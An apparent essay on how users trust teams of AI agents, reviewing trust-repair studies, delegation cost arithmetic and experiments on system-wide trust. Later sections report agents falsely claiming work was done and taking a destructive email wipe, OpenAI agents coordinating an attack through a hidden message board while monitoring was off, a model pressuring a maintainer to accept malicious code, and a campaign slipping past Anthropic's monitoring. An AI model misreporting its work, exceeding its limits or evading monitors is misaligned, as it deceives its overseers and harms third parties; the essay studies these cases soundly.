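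Mayer and colleagues' model is also difficult to apply here because they designed it for one party trusting one other. In the shared-budget example, either researcher could be right that their agent is able, benevolent and honest and still get a poor result. Skilled agents can also produce poor results by miscoordinating, so a user needs evidence about how the agents work together as well as about each one.

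### Why the two failures might need different repair

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested whether people forgive incompetence and dishonesty differently. They asked 200 students to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant and showed them a filmed interview. The recruiter told the applicant that, according to references from her last employer, she had filed a tax return that understated a client's income. She had allegedly misunderstood the tax rules in one version and understated the income on purpose in another. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied the allegation and blamed office politics.

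An apology generally restored more trust when the accusation was about competence, while a denial generally restored more when it was about integrity. This pattern appeared in the students' views of her integrity, their willingness to hire her and the responsibilities they would give her, but not in their views of her competence or in a general measure of their willingness to take a risk on her.

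Kim and colleagues explain this by how people interpret a single act. One excellent performance shows that a person has the skill, and a poor one may be a bad day. A single honest act shows little, because dishonest people often behave honestly when it suits them, but most observers take a single dishonest act as proof of dishonesty because they assume an honest person would never cheat. Admitting to a mistake therefore does little harm to trust and makes the promise to improve believable, while admitting to deliberate fraud confirms that the person is dishonest.

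In a second experiment, 444 students also learned whether an official investigation had found the applicant guilty or innocent. The difference between competence and integrity remained on four of the five measures. A denial followed by proof of guilt generally did more damage than an apology. But on most measures, applicants guilty of the deliberate fraud lost almost nothing by denying it first. Neither response seems to have restored trust completely.

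If users judge software in a similar way, a company whose agents miscoordinated could recover much of the lost trust by admitting the fault and fixing the handoff. An admission would recover less trust after goal misalignment, because the user would doubt what the system was for. A change the user can verify, such as removing the budget agent's permission to cancel bookings, would be better evidence than an admission. The success of denial shows only that it persuades people, and a company that falsely denies a misaligned goal leaves its users with worse grounds for trust.

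Kim and colleagues studied people judging a person, so applying their findings to software is also an inference, which needs to be tested in experiments on trust lost in automated systems. The faulty tax return in their study was the same in both versions, and only the alleged reason for it differed. A trip ruined by AI agents also looks the same whatever the cause, so the company's explanation may determine how much trust it loses, which gives companies a reason to describe every failure as a coordination bug.

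### When to delegate without checking

A user doesn't need complete trust to hand over a task, because checking the result can replace some of it. Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as a way to avoid the risk of trusting. *Trust decision-making in multi-agent systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2011) lists monitoring, incentives and reputation among the controls that can make delegation reasonable when trust is low.

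Simple arithmetic shows when a check is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that the system succeeds, L the loss from an uncaught failure, and c the cost of a check that catches every error in time to prevent the loss. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. With one, the user pays c. The user should therefore skip the check only when

(1 − p)L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L.

If a ruined trip costs $500 and a check takes $20 worth of the user's time, skipping the check is worthwhile only if p, the probability that the system is right, exceeds 1 − 20/500, or 96%. A system that is right 95% of the time falls just short of this.

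Even a small rate of miscoordination can use up much of what automation saves. Suppose the system saves its user $30 of work per trip before any checks or losses. Four agents each do their job correctly 99.5% of the time, independently of one another, so all four succeed on about 98% of trips. Suppose also that on 3% of those trips, each agent's work is correct but the results don't fit together.

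| What can go wrong | Chance of success | Expected loss without a check | Cheaper choice | Net gain per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | $0 | Skip the check | $30 |
| An agent fails at its own job | 98% | $10 | Skip the check | $20 |
| The parts may also fail to fit together | 95% | $25 | Check | $10 |

Miscoordination has cut the gain from $20 to $10, although each agent's own record is as good as before. If the system had saved only $20 of work, the check would have left no gain.

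Real checks miss some failures. If a check catches only a fraction d of them, it prevents an expected loss of d(1 − p)L, and the user should skip it when that is less than c. With d = 0.5, the success rate above which the user should skip the check falls from 96% to 92%, because the check prevents less loss even though the system is no safer. At a success rate of 95%, the user would do best to skip this weak check and accept an expected loss of $25, which leaves a gain of $5. At 90%, the check would be worth making, but its cost and the remaining expected losses would total $45 per trip, so the user would do better to book by hand.

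The value of checking also depends on what the user checks. A user who confirms separately that the room exists, the price is right and the meeting is in the calendar will catch the agents' individual errors but miss a hotel that is an hour from the meeting. These checks cost $20 and prevent only about $10 of expected loss. Comparing the hotel's address with the location of the first meeting might cost $5 and prevent about $15. If the user makes only that comparison and accepts the remaining 2% risk, the net gain rises to about $15, more than from checking everything.

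Resolution also lowers the user's cost in this calculation. A user who expects every trip to have a 90% chance of success will check them all, at $20 each. A user who knows that simple trips succeed 99% of the time and complicated ones 81% can check only the complicated half. The average cost per trip then falls to $12.50, because each simple trip has an expected loss of $5 and each complicated one needs a $20 check.

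The hardest part of applying the rule is estimating p. If the true success rate were 96%, a run of 74 successful trips would happen about 5% of the time, so a user needs roughly that many successes in a row to be fairly confident that the rate is higher. Even this assumes that the trips are similar and the system doesn't change. Goal misalignment makes a good record especially misleading. A budget agent that chooses hotels only by price will look perfect as long as the cheapest hotel is near the client, and the user can't tell from its record when the cheapest hotel will first be far away.

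Checking too much can also hurt performance. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested how far language models trust one another in a survival game, where four agents could escape only if one of them gave the correct four-part password. Each agent knew one part and could check another for a coin. A wrong password killed the agent that gave it, but if nobody offered a password, the game penalized indecision by eliminating an agent at random. With a partner that was always right, four of the six models made roughly 60–85% fewer checks than they did without any memory of earlier games. Gemini 2.5 Flash still checked almost six times per game. It scored worst in every scenario with an unreliable partner, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. The game punished delay heavily, so the result doesn't show that frequent checking is harmful in general.

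### Whether people can trust AI or only rely on it

Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to cases where the trusted party seems to act by its own will. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Some philosophers think that a person who depends on an AI agent likewise takes a risk without trusting it.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on current AI, and be disappointed when it fails, but cannot trust it. In Ryan's account, a person who trusts another party is confident in its competence and would be hurt if it failed. The person must also expect the party to act out of goodwill or a moral commitment, and the party must be capable of betrayal. Ryan says AI cannot meet these last two conditions because it feels nothing about being relied on and cannot bear moral responsibility.

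Ryan illustrates the difference with a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. If they know this, they can rely on his behaviour without trusting him, and a lapse would disappoint them rather than betray them. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines ordering the robot chauffeur of a self-driving car to drive through a red light because his wife urgently needs a hospital. The robot refuses. He feels let down, but admits that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, since its programming left it no choice.

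Ryan's concern is partly practical, because calling AI trustworthy could let companies shift the blame for harm onto their products. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, made a similar complaint about the group's guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Baltes and colleagues report that he called the term conceptual nonsense and accused companies of using it to look ethical.

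Tavani and Jeff Buechner defend a broader view of trust, which Ryan discusses at length. They start from the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker's observation that people often trust a whole setting, such as a city or a hospital, without singling out anyone in it. People expect those who work there to behave as they should, and hardly think about it. Buechner and Tavani argue that this trust can extend to a mixed network of people, organisations and artificial agents, such as the one behind an auction on eBay.

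Ryan replies that eBay's users trust the company and its staff to treat them fairly, but only rely on its software. Buechner and Tavani say that a passenger who gets poor service can resent the airline without resenting any particular employee. By the same reasoning, Ryan argues, a person can trust an organisation without trusting each of its parts, so an AI isn't something one can trust just because it is part of a trusted organisation.

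This is a good reply to the claim that people trust the software itself, but a weaker one to the claim that they trust the network as a whole, because Ryan allows that organisations may be proper objects of trust. The remaining disagreement is about whether a network that acts mostly through machines still includes someone who has made a commitment to the user. A travel company that runs all its own agents clearly does, but a loose collection of agents belonging to a dozen firms may not.

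Mark Coeckelbergh defends a weaker notion of trust. He holds that people can have "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to them as social partners, whether or not the machines meet the full conditions for trust. Ryan considers this misplaced trust, which can mislead people about what AI can do. But users may have the attitude Coeckelbergh describes, and researchers can measure whether it matches the system's performance, even if Ryan is right that it should have another name.

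On Ryan's view, the traveller is asking both how far to rely on the agents and whether to trust the people who built and run them. The delegation rule answers much of the first question, since it needs only probabilities and costs. Goal misalignment mostly concerns the second. If a company secretly designed its budget agent to favour hotels that pay the company a commission, the company has betrayed the traveller, because the agent is working as designed. Lee and See's idea of purpose fits Ryan's view well, because it already refers to what the designers intended.

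On Buechner and Tavani's view, the traveller can ask whether the service as a whole will treat its users as it should. The traveller can then hold the service to account without knowing which agent changed the hotel booking, but does need to know who will answer for the service. On Coeckelbergh's view, the traveller may treat the agents much like human assistants, and the question becomes whether this leads the traveller to trust them more than their record justifies.

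## How far one agent's failure lowers trust in the others

When a budget agent ruins a trip, the user may distrust only that agent or the booking and calendar agents as well. People show component-specific trust if they judge each automated part by its own record, so a failure lowers trust only in the part that failed. With system-wide trust, one part's failure lowers trust in every part. Researchers usually treat any loss of trust in the other parts as a sign of system-wide trust, even when trust in the failed part falls the most.

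### Experiments with gauges and drones

In early experiments in the 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reports that trust in the faulty subsystem changed without affecting trust in the other two, a pattern called component-specific trust.

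Later experiments mostly found the opposite. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 participants do a tracking task that simulated a drone flight while they watched two gauges, each with an automated aid of different reliability. Participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability.

This design made it hard to judge the aids separately, because one faulty aid was half the system and the flying task competed for attention. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes how Rice and Geels addressed both problems by using four gauges and dropping the flying task. The unreliable aid still lowered trust in the others. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels,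 Rice and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar four-gauge test, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable, in which participants received information and feedback about the aids. This improved their overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still largely followed a system-wide pattern.

Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, made one of eight aids 70% reliable and the other seven perfect. The faulty aid gave false alarms in one version and missed real failures in the other. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the perfect aids, but false alarms had the larger effect.

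Making a system's components look different did little to stop distrust from spreading between them. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which people worked with four drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Distrust spread as much as it did among four similar drones, perhaps because people still saw each one as just another drone. In another experiment, feedback on each component's performance led people to rate the components differently, but the unreliable component still lowered trust in the reliable ones.

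People can also distrust a group more than its results justify. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* reports an online experiment in which people were less willing to rely on a robot swarm with degraded members, even after the analysis controlled for how many targets the swarm found.

### Imagined failures on planes and in cars

Distrust can spread from machines to the people who work with them. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice asked 392 people, half from India and half from the United States, to imagine a commercial flight. In one version, the automated system that operates the oxygen masks failed. Participants then rated their trust in that system, in four other devices (the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat-back screens), and in five people or groups, from the pilot to the airline's chief executive.

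Participants who read about the failure rated the unrelated devices and the people lower, and the Americans reacted more strongly than the Indians. A statistical analysis suggested that participants' feelings about the flight explained most of this loss of trust. But Mehta and Rice measured feelings and trust in the same survey, so they cannot show that bad feelings caused the distrust rather than the other way round.

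Rice and colleagues found a similar spread in two smaller studies. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight and 120 others to imagine a trip in a rental car. About half of each group read about a failure. On the flight, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and in the car, the low-fuel light came on with the tank almost full. The rest read the same story without the failure. The faulty light lowered trust in the car's other devices, such as the cruise control and antilock brakes. People who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust in the devices that still worked. These feelings explained 21% of the variation in lost trust in the aircraft study and 18% in the car study. Age, gender and income did not predict the loss, but with only about 50 to 60 people in each failure group, the studies could easily have missed weak effects.

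### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tested whether giving each part of a system a separate identity would stop one part's failure from lowering trust in the others. They had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had four assistants with different names and voices, one per room. All the rooms worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living-room system worked only 60% of the time.

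| Average trust (0–100) | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (became unreliable) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell only for the living room, and the small changes for the other rooms were not statistically significant. With one voice, trust in the other three rooms rose. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because the living room's failures seem to have changed people's view of rooms that worked as well as before. However, distrust did not spread to the reliable rooms, which may have looked better by comparison.

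The four-voice design also did not clearly produce better calibrated trust. Students in both groups began with trust of about 45 out of 100 in a system that had not yet made any mistakes. By the end, the one-voice group's trust in the three rooms with perfect automation was closer to what the automation deserved, while the four-voice group still trusted those rooms too little. Both groups used the living-room automation less once it became unreliable, and the number of voices had no significant effect on how students used the system.

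The task was easy, nothing bad happened if the lights were wrong, and the session lasted under an hour. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people may need spare time and attention to judge parts separately, which participants in many gauge experiments did not have. Experience may matter too, because the three studies that ran over several days are among the few that found component-specific trust.

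### What is known about language-model agents

All these experiments used simple aids or imagined failures. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether one agent's failure lowers users' trust in the other members of a team of language-model agents. *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (2025) describes trust in multi-agent systems as largely unexplored, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still lists as an open question whether users perceive an agent's reliability accurately.

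Related experiments have had mixed results. In one test from *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a human expert who had AI support. When the expert failed, trust in the expert fell, but trust in the AI and in the team showed no statistically significant change. Because the human failed rather than the AI, this is weak evidence about whether distrust spreads from one AI agent to another.

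People seem to generalise readily from one AI system to others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found, across 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, that people generalised failures of government AI systems more broadly than failures by human officials.

Deliberate harm by one AI system can also affect people's view of others. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) described an AI or human assistant that downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In an experiment with 720 people, this led participants to think worse of the morals of chatbot assistants in general if the culprit was an AI, or of human assistants in general if the culprit was human. A second experiment, with 684 people, gave the culprit a name and asked about all AIs and all humans. The bad impression spread to all AIs but not to all humans, possibly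 because people see AIs as more alike.

The assistant knowingly worked against its employer, which is closer to goal misalignment than a faulty gauge is. But Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgements rather than trust, and their participants read about an imaginary assistant instead of depending on a real one.

### When the spread is reasonable

Researchers often treat system-wide trust as a mistake, but whether it is one depends on how closely the parts' reliability is connected. Suppose an agent is good with probability 0.8, in which case it succeeds at 95% of its tasks. Otherwise it is poor and succeeds at 60%. Before seeing any results, a user should expect it to succeed with probability

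0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88.

Now the agent fails once. Good agents fail 5% of the time and poor ones 40%, so the probability that this one is good falls to

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40) = 1/3.

After the failure, the forecast for the agent's next task becomes 1/3 × 0.95 + 2/3 × 0.60, or about 72%. If each agent's quality is independent of the others', the failure is no evidence about a second agent, and the forecast for that agent stays at 88%. If all the agents share one underlying quality, the second agent's forecast also falls to about 72%, even though it has not failed.

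Distrust can also reasonably spread among independent agents when the user doesn't know which one failed. If four of these agents each handle one part of a trip, and the user learns only that at least one failed, the user has some reason to suspect each of them.

| What the user knows | Forecast for the agent that failed | Forecast for each other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has failed yet | – | 88% |
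| One agent failed, and quality is independent | 72% | 88% |
| One agent failed, and all share one quality | 72% | 72% |
| At least one of four independent agents failed, but not which | 85% | 85% |

Component-specific trust therefore requires knowing which component failed, but in a multi-agent system, it may be that no single component did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* separates cases where the records are incomplete or hard to interpret from what it calls diffuse causation, where harm arises from many individually reasonable actions. Better records can help identify the failed component if there is one. When the cause is diffuse, a user has good reason to lower trust in how the agents work together, even if each agent deserves as much trust as before.

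A failure should lower trust less after a long good record. If agents that share one quality have completed ten tasks without a mistake, the forecast is 94.9%, and one failure lowers it only to 94.3%. If the failure comes first, the team needs five successes in a row to bring its forecast back to at least 88%. These figures assume that the agents' quality never changes. A failure just after a software update would be more worrying, because the old record might no longer apply.

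By this standard, the gauge experiments are fairly good evidence of a mistake, because the experimenters set each aid's reliability separately and participants could learn from experience that some aids were perfect. The airliner study is less clear. Its participants had no record of how the landing gear had performed, and they could reasonably suspect that an airline with faulty oxygen masks also neglected other maintenance. Lower trust in the chief executive makes sense for the same reason. Since nobody specified how reliable the imaginary landing gear was, the study can't show whether participants lost too much trust or too little.

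The same question arises when one AI system does several jobs. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) argues that a rational user would reset beliefs about a multipurpose system for each new task, because its performance may vary. This goes too far if some general quality of the system affects every task, because success or failure at one is then evidence about the next. But users may carry over too much. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research in which people's expectations of a multipurpose system depended on their early experiences and changed only slowly across tasks.

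People may also misjudge which failures are informative. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) proposes that people infer a lot from an AI's failure at something humans find easy, and tests this in laboratory experiments. A traveller might lose confidence in a whole team of agents because one got a date wrong, even if such mistakes are poor evidence of how the team handles harder work.

### Why agents built on one model tend to fail together

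Agents built on one model are closer to the shared-quality case because they have the same training and so share many weaknesses. In earlier experiments, near-identical agents made the same choices, and they tend to make the same errors too. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly agents' errors were correlated on a set of two-option questions. A correlation of 0 would mean that one agent's error gave no information about another's, and 1 would mean that they always erred together. The average was 0.68 between agents built on the same model and 0.40 between agents built on different ones.

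If N agents have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Ten agents on one model were therefore worth about 1.4 independent agents, and ten on different models about 2.2. In a simulated prediction market, ten agents built on one model answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than the 70.2% for a single agent.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that steers a model towards answers that people or other models rate higher. In one model family, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Most tests used small open models, and the questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made shared errors more likely.

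Some of the correlation may also come from the questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models can succeed and fail together simply because some questions are easy and others hard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures correlation more strictly, by how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. A question's difficulty can explain why both models get it wrong, but it doesn't as easily explain why they would choose the same wrong answer from several.

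These tests gave every agent the same question, whereas agents in a team usually do different jobs. If a budget agent ignores a condition in its instructions, a calendar agent built on the same model may well do the same. If the budget agent fails because a hotel's website is down, the failure is little evidence about the calendar agent. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the agents all have the same level of quality, and a 50% chance that each agent's quality is independent of the others'. One failure should then lower the user's forecast for another agent from 88% to about 80%, halfway between the forecasts for the two cases.

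### How agents treat a partner that has failed

Agents also have to decide how much to rely on one another. Their behaviour affects how much a user pays for checking and how quickly the work gets done, but it is not evidence about users' trust.

Chen studied this in the survival game where four agents need a shared password to escape. The model under test played three of the agents, and a script played the fourth, so Chen could control when that agent answered wrongly. The other agents never saw the wrong answer directly and had to infer it when agents endorsed conflicting answers or when an agent died after giving a wrong password. Chen ran each pattern of failures ten times per model, with 11 games per run, and the condition with a perfectly reliable partner five times. The agents carried a summary of past games from one game to the next.

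After the partner failed once, in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed a much larger share of their checks at it than they did without memory of past games. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not, and Chen concludes that they respond to a failure by checking the whole team again, including teammates that had never failed.

The absolute numbers of checks lead to a different conclusion. Multiplying each model's average number of checks by the share aimed at the partner gives a rough count of checks on the partner, and the remainder is a rough count for everyone else.

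| Checks per game | On the partner: always reliable | On the partner: after one failure | On the others: partner always reliable | On the others: after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 1.17 | 1.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 1.67 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 2.00 |

After one teammate failed, Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all checked the others more often. Gemini's checks on them increased the most, roughly tripling, while Sonnet's hardly changed. So a model can single out the agent that failed and still check the others more. With so few runs, the differences between models are only suggestive.

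Checking the others may be reasonable in this game. When an agent dies after giving a four-part password, the survivors know that some part was wrong but may not know which, just as the traveller knows only that the trip failed.

Agents focused their suspicion more narrowly when they had more evidence about which agent was at fault. After the partner failed in the first two games, Opus and Sonnet aimed more than half of their checks at it, and they checked the others less than when the partner had always been reliable. When the partner instead failed in the first and fifth games, Opus aimed only 37% of its checks at it and Sonnet only 24%. An agent that only counted failures would have treated the two patterns alike, and the second pattern included a more recent failure. The puzzles were simple arithmetic and the partner followed a fixed script, so agents may behave differently in real work.

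Chen's game shows how much agents check, but not how much they should. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios for which they could calculate the best decision exactly. In each scenario, a model decided three times whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work, help it or take over. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 97% of scenarios. The other six did so in 57% to 82%.

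The weaker models often adjusted in the right direction after seeing evidence but were too cautious throughout. In one scenario, the cheapest choice was a basic contract after a partner succeeded and a performance-based contract after it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 instead chose the performance-based contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure.

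Models also bought checks they did not need. In 32 scenarios, the best first move was to check neither partner, but the seven models together bought 108 checks. Of these, 61 would not have lowered the expected cost of the later decisions even if they had been free.

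## Do these failures undermine trust? The argument step by step

Scibelli and colleagues concluded from their imagined trip that the user would lose trust in the agents. Turning this into a general claim about miscoordination and goal misalignment takes five premises:

1. The failures are common enough to matter to users.
2. Users learn of them.
3. Users cannot tell which agent or cause was at fault.
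4. Users therefore trust the whole system less.
5. Users who trust the system less give it fewer tasks or check more of its work.

If all five hold, these failures undermine trust and use up some of the time that agents save. But the argument requires users to see enough to know that something went wrong and too little to explain it, and those two conditions are hard to meet together. A traveller who wakes up an hour from the client's office meets both. One who never learns that the agents overpaid for the flight doesn't know that anything went wrong, and one who can read in a log that the budget agent moved the hotel can explain the failure.

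### How common is common enough?

When a lot is at stake, even a low failure rate makes checking worthwhile. In the earlier example, where a ruined trip cost $500 and a check cost $20, checking paid off once more than 4% of trips failed. Teams of language-model agents have failed far more often than that in tests. Pairs of coding agents failed about three in four CooperBench tasks, and nearly half of the attempts that Pitre and colleagues studied ended with a wrong answer.

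Those figures overstate the problem for everyday use, because researchers look for hard tasks and some of the failures were plain reasoning errors. When Xia and colleagues tested changes that developers had already made to Django, only one run in 834 showed a clash. The premise is therefore safe to assume for people who give agents expensive tasks with many connected parts, but it may be false for those who ask for a few restaurant suggestions.

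### Agents that report unfinished work as done

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to trick, confuse and overload six agents. Each agent had an owner, a virtual machine and an email account, and people other than its owner could message it. The agent software's security guidance advises against exposing agents to strangers this way. The researchers wanted to show that certain failures can happen, so they did not measure how often.

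In several cases, agents reported success when they had failed. One researcher told an agent called Ash a secret and later asked it to delete the email that mentioned the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it wiped the email setup on its own machine instead and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner saw the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website and had to reinstall the mail software.

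Ash also published a post that named six researchers without their consent. When one of them objected, Ash removed the names from its stored files and said the record was gone, but its current conversation still contained them. Another researcher noticed when Ash revealed in a private chat that it still knew the name. In a third case, an agent announced that it would refuse a certain kind of request in future, but the researchers did not find the new rule in its memory files.

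Shapira and colleagues point out that a false report of this kind differs from a chatbot's wrong answer because people and other agents may base later decisions on it. In a team, another agent may well be the first to receive it. Some CooperBench runs failed in this way.

Agreement between agents can also mislead an owner. Two agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the claim and congratulated each other, but they had checked it by asking the account that was supposedly stolen. An owner who saw them agree might think they had made two separate checks.

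People noticed other failures quickly. In a later test, a researcher posing as Ash's owner got it to send its contacts an urgent false warning about someone, and several recipients asked about the warning within minutes. Whether people learned of a failure therefore depended more on whether it disturbed anyone than on how serious it was.

### What the public learned from three incidents

Most users of agents hear about serious failures from the news rather than from their own tasks. Anderson (2026) reviews three such failures in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

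| Incident | What happened | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | OpenAI's agents attacked the company during security tests and coordinated through a hidden message board | OpenAI researchers described the coordination at a security conference on 5 August 2026 |
| Test by the UK AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs | The institute, on 4 August 2026 |
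| Espionage campaign | A hacking group used a team of Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring did not recognise the campaign from its separate parts | Anthropic, in November 2025 |

In each case, the public depended on a developer or tester to disclose what had happened. Even OpenAI missed some of what its agents were doing. It had deliberately switched off monitoring for these tests, and it removed the agents' first message board without recognizing what it was. The agents later set up another. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack.

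Outside investigations of the OpenAI incident were still under way in late August 2026. The US standards agency NIST had already started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February, prioritising identity, authorisation and security. We can't infer from either how ordinary users reacted.

It also isn't obvious how they should have reacted. None of the three incidents was a case of miscoordination. OpenAI's agents coordinated well on something their developer didn't want. The hackers' agents were aligned with their principals, and harmed other people by doing what the hackers wanted. Someone who uses agents to book hotels might reasonably think worse of the companies involved without expecting more booking mistakes.

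### When failures stay hidden, trust can be too high

The most serious objection to the argument is that many failures are silent, meaning users see no sign of them. These failures give users no reason to trust the system less, so they continue to trust it more than it deserves.

The earlier delegation rule shows what this can cost. Suppose a system fails on a fraction f of a user's trips, and the user notices a fraction v of those failures. The user sees a failure rate of vf. A check that costs c and prevents a loss of L is worth making when the true failure rate is above c/L. A user who goes by visible failures alone will wrongly skip the check whenever

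vf < c/L < f.

Suppose the system fails on 10% of trips and the user notices three in ten of those failures. If a failure loses $500 and a check costs $20, the threshold for checking is a 4% failure rate. The user sees a rate of only 3% and stops checking. The expected loss is then $50 per trip, compared with $20 for a check that catches everything. If the user had noticed half of the failures, they would have seen a 5% rate and kept checking. This assumes that unnoticed failures cost as much as noticed ones, for example because the user blames the hotel or gets the bill months later.

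Checking is one of the main ways of finding failures, so a user who stops checking will notice fewer of them and feel more confident. That confidence can make the user less likely to start checking again.

Polished work makes this more likely. In *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) studied a workflow at a large software company in which an agent drafts software design documents and people review every draft. Thirteen architects and engineers each spent about half an hour producing and reviewing a draft, then answered questions about it. Nine found or suspected at least one error, and one of the drafts described the wrong component. The four who noticed no errors all lacked both knowledge of the feature and time to review the draft. One participant warned that people sometimes try to skip the review because the document looks so professional.

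Nine of the thirteen participants also accepted the draft largely as it stood, so at least five of those nine noticed or suspected a problem. Several said they accepted it because of the time limit and would normally review more carefully. People with deadlines at work may be in a similar position.

### Can users tell what went wrong?

Users rarely have the records needed to find the cause of a failure, and they can misread what they do see. *Agents of Chaos* describes an incident before one of its tests in which two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly. Their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages to continue.

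Another agent repeatedly stopped mid-answer on politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of a Hong Kong media owner, and displayed only "An unknown error occurred". Shapira and colleagues traced the interruptions to the Chinese company that provided the underlying model. A user who saw that message could easily have blamed the agent, the network or a software bug. The researchers add that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's, and even engineers with complete records often fail to locate the faulty step.

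So this premise has good support, but it leads to distrust less directly than the argument implies, because the effect of not knowing the cause depends on whom the user suspects. A user who knows that some agent failed, but not which, has reason to trust all of them somewhat less, as the earlier calculation with four independent agents showed. But a user who blames the hotel for a booking that the agents got wrong will trust the agents as much as before.

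### Does trust fall? Predictable and unpredictable errors

Several experiments show that people trust an automated partner less when it works badly or against their wishes. The one closest to miscoordination tested whether erratic errors reduce trust more than regular ones.

In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), 30 people defended cities from missiles in a video game. An agent aimed the gun and the player fired it, but the player could take over the aiming at any time. Each player worked with five agents in turn. Two of the agents were equally accurate when playing without a human, but one always missed in the same direction while the other's misses were scattered. Two less accurate agents differed in the same way, and the fifth was perfect.

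| Agent | Trust (1–11) | Seconds per 90-second round in which the player took over | Missiles destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, predictable errors | 7.8 | 5 | 82% |
| Accurate, scattered errors | 6.3 | 11 | 72% |
| Inaccurate, predictable errors | 2.2 | 24 | 60% |
| Inaccurate, scattered errors | 2.2 | 28 | 58% |
| Perfect | 10.6 | 1 | 98% |

Players trusted the predictable agent more when the agents were accurate, but predictability made no difference to trust when they were inaccurate. Daronnat and colleagues conclude that people can adapt to regular errors. But players also destroyed more missiles with the accurate and predictable agent, so they may have trusted it because of the better joint result rather than its predictability.

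Miscoordination often looks erratic to a user because it depends on which agent read a record first. A misaligned budget agent that always picks the cheapest room makes a regular error, which the user can learn to correct. If the result carries over from aiming a gun to planning trips, occasional miscoordination could reduce trust in a good system more than a steady bias would. However, participants in the experiment didn't have to wonder about the agent's motives, and a user who discovers that an agent is pursuing a different goal may not care how regular its errors are.

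### Does trust fall when goals differ?

*The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simulated smart home. In a conflict, the home acted against something the user had just done, for instance by turning off a light to save energy. The study collected 324 responses online and kept about 128 after removing unreliable ones. Average trust was 5.70 with strong and frequent conflicts and 6.30 with few or none, a small difference of about a third of the typical spread between people.

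Halvachi and colleagues report that conflicts damaged trust more when the home had more control. But average trust was lowest in homes that only gave information or suggestions (5.12) and higher in homes that acted without asking (5.83). With 16 versions of the home and about eight people in each, chance could account for some of this.

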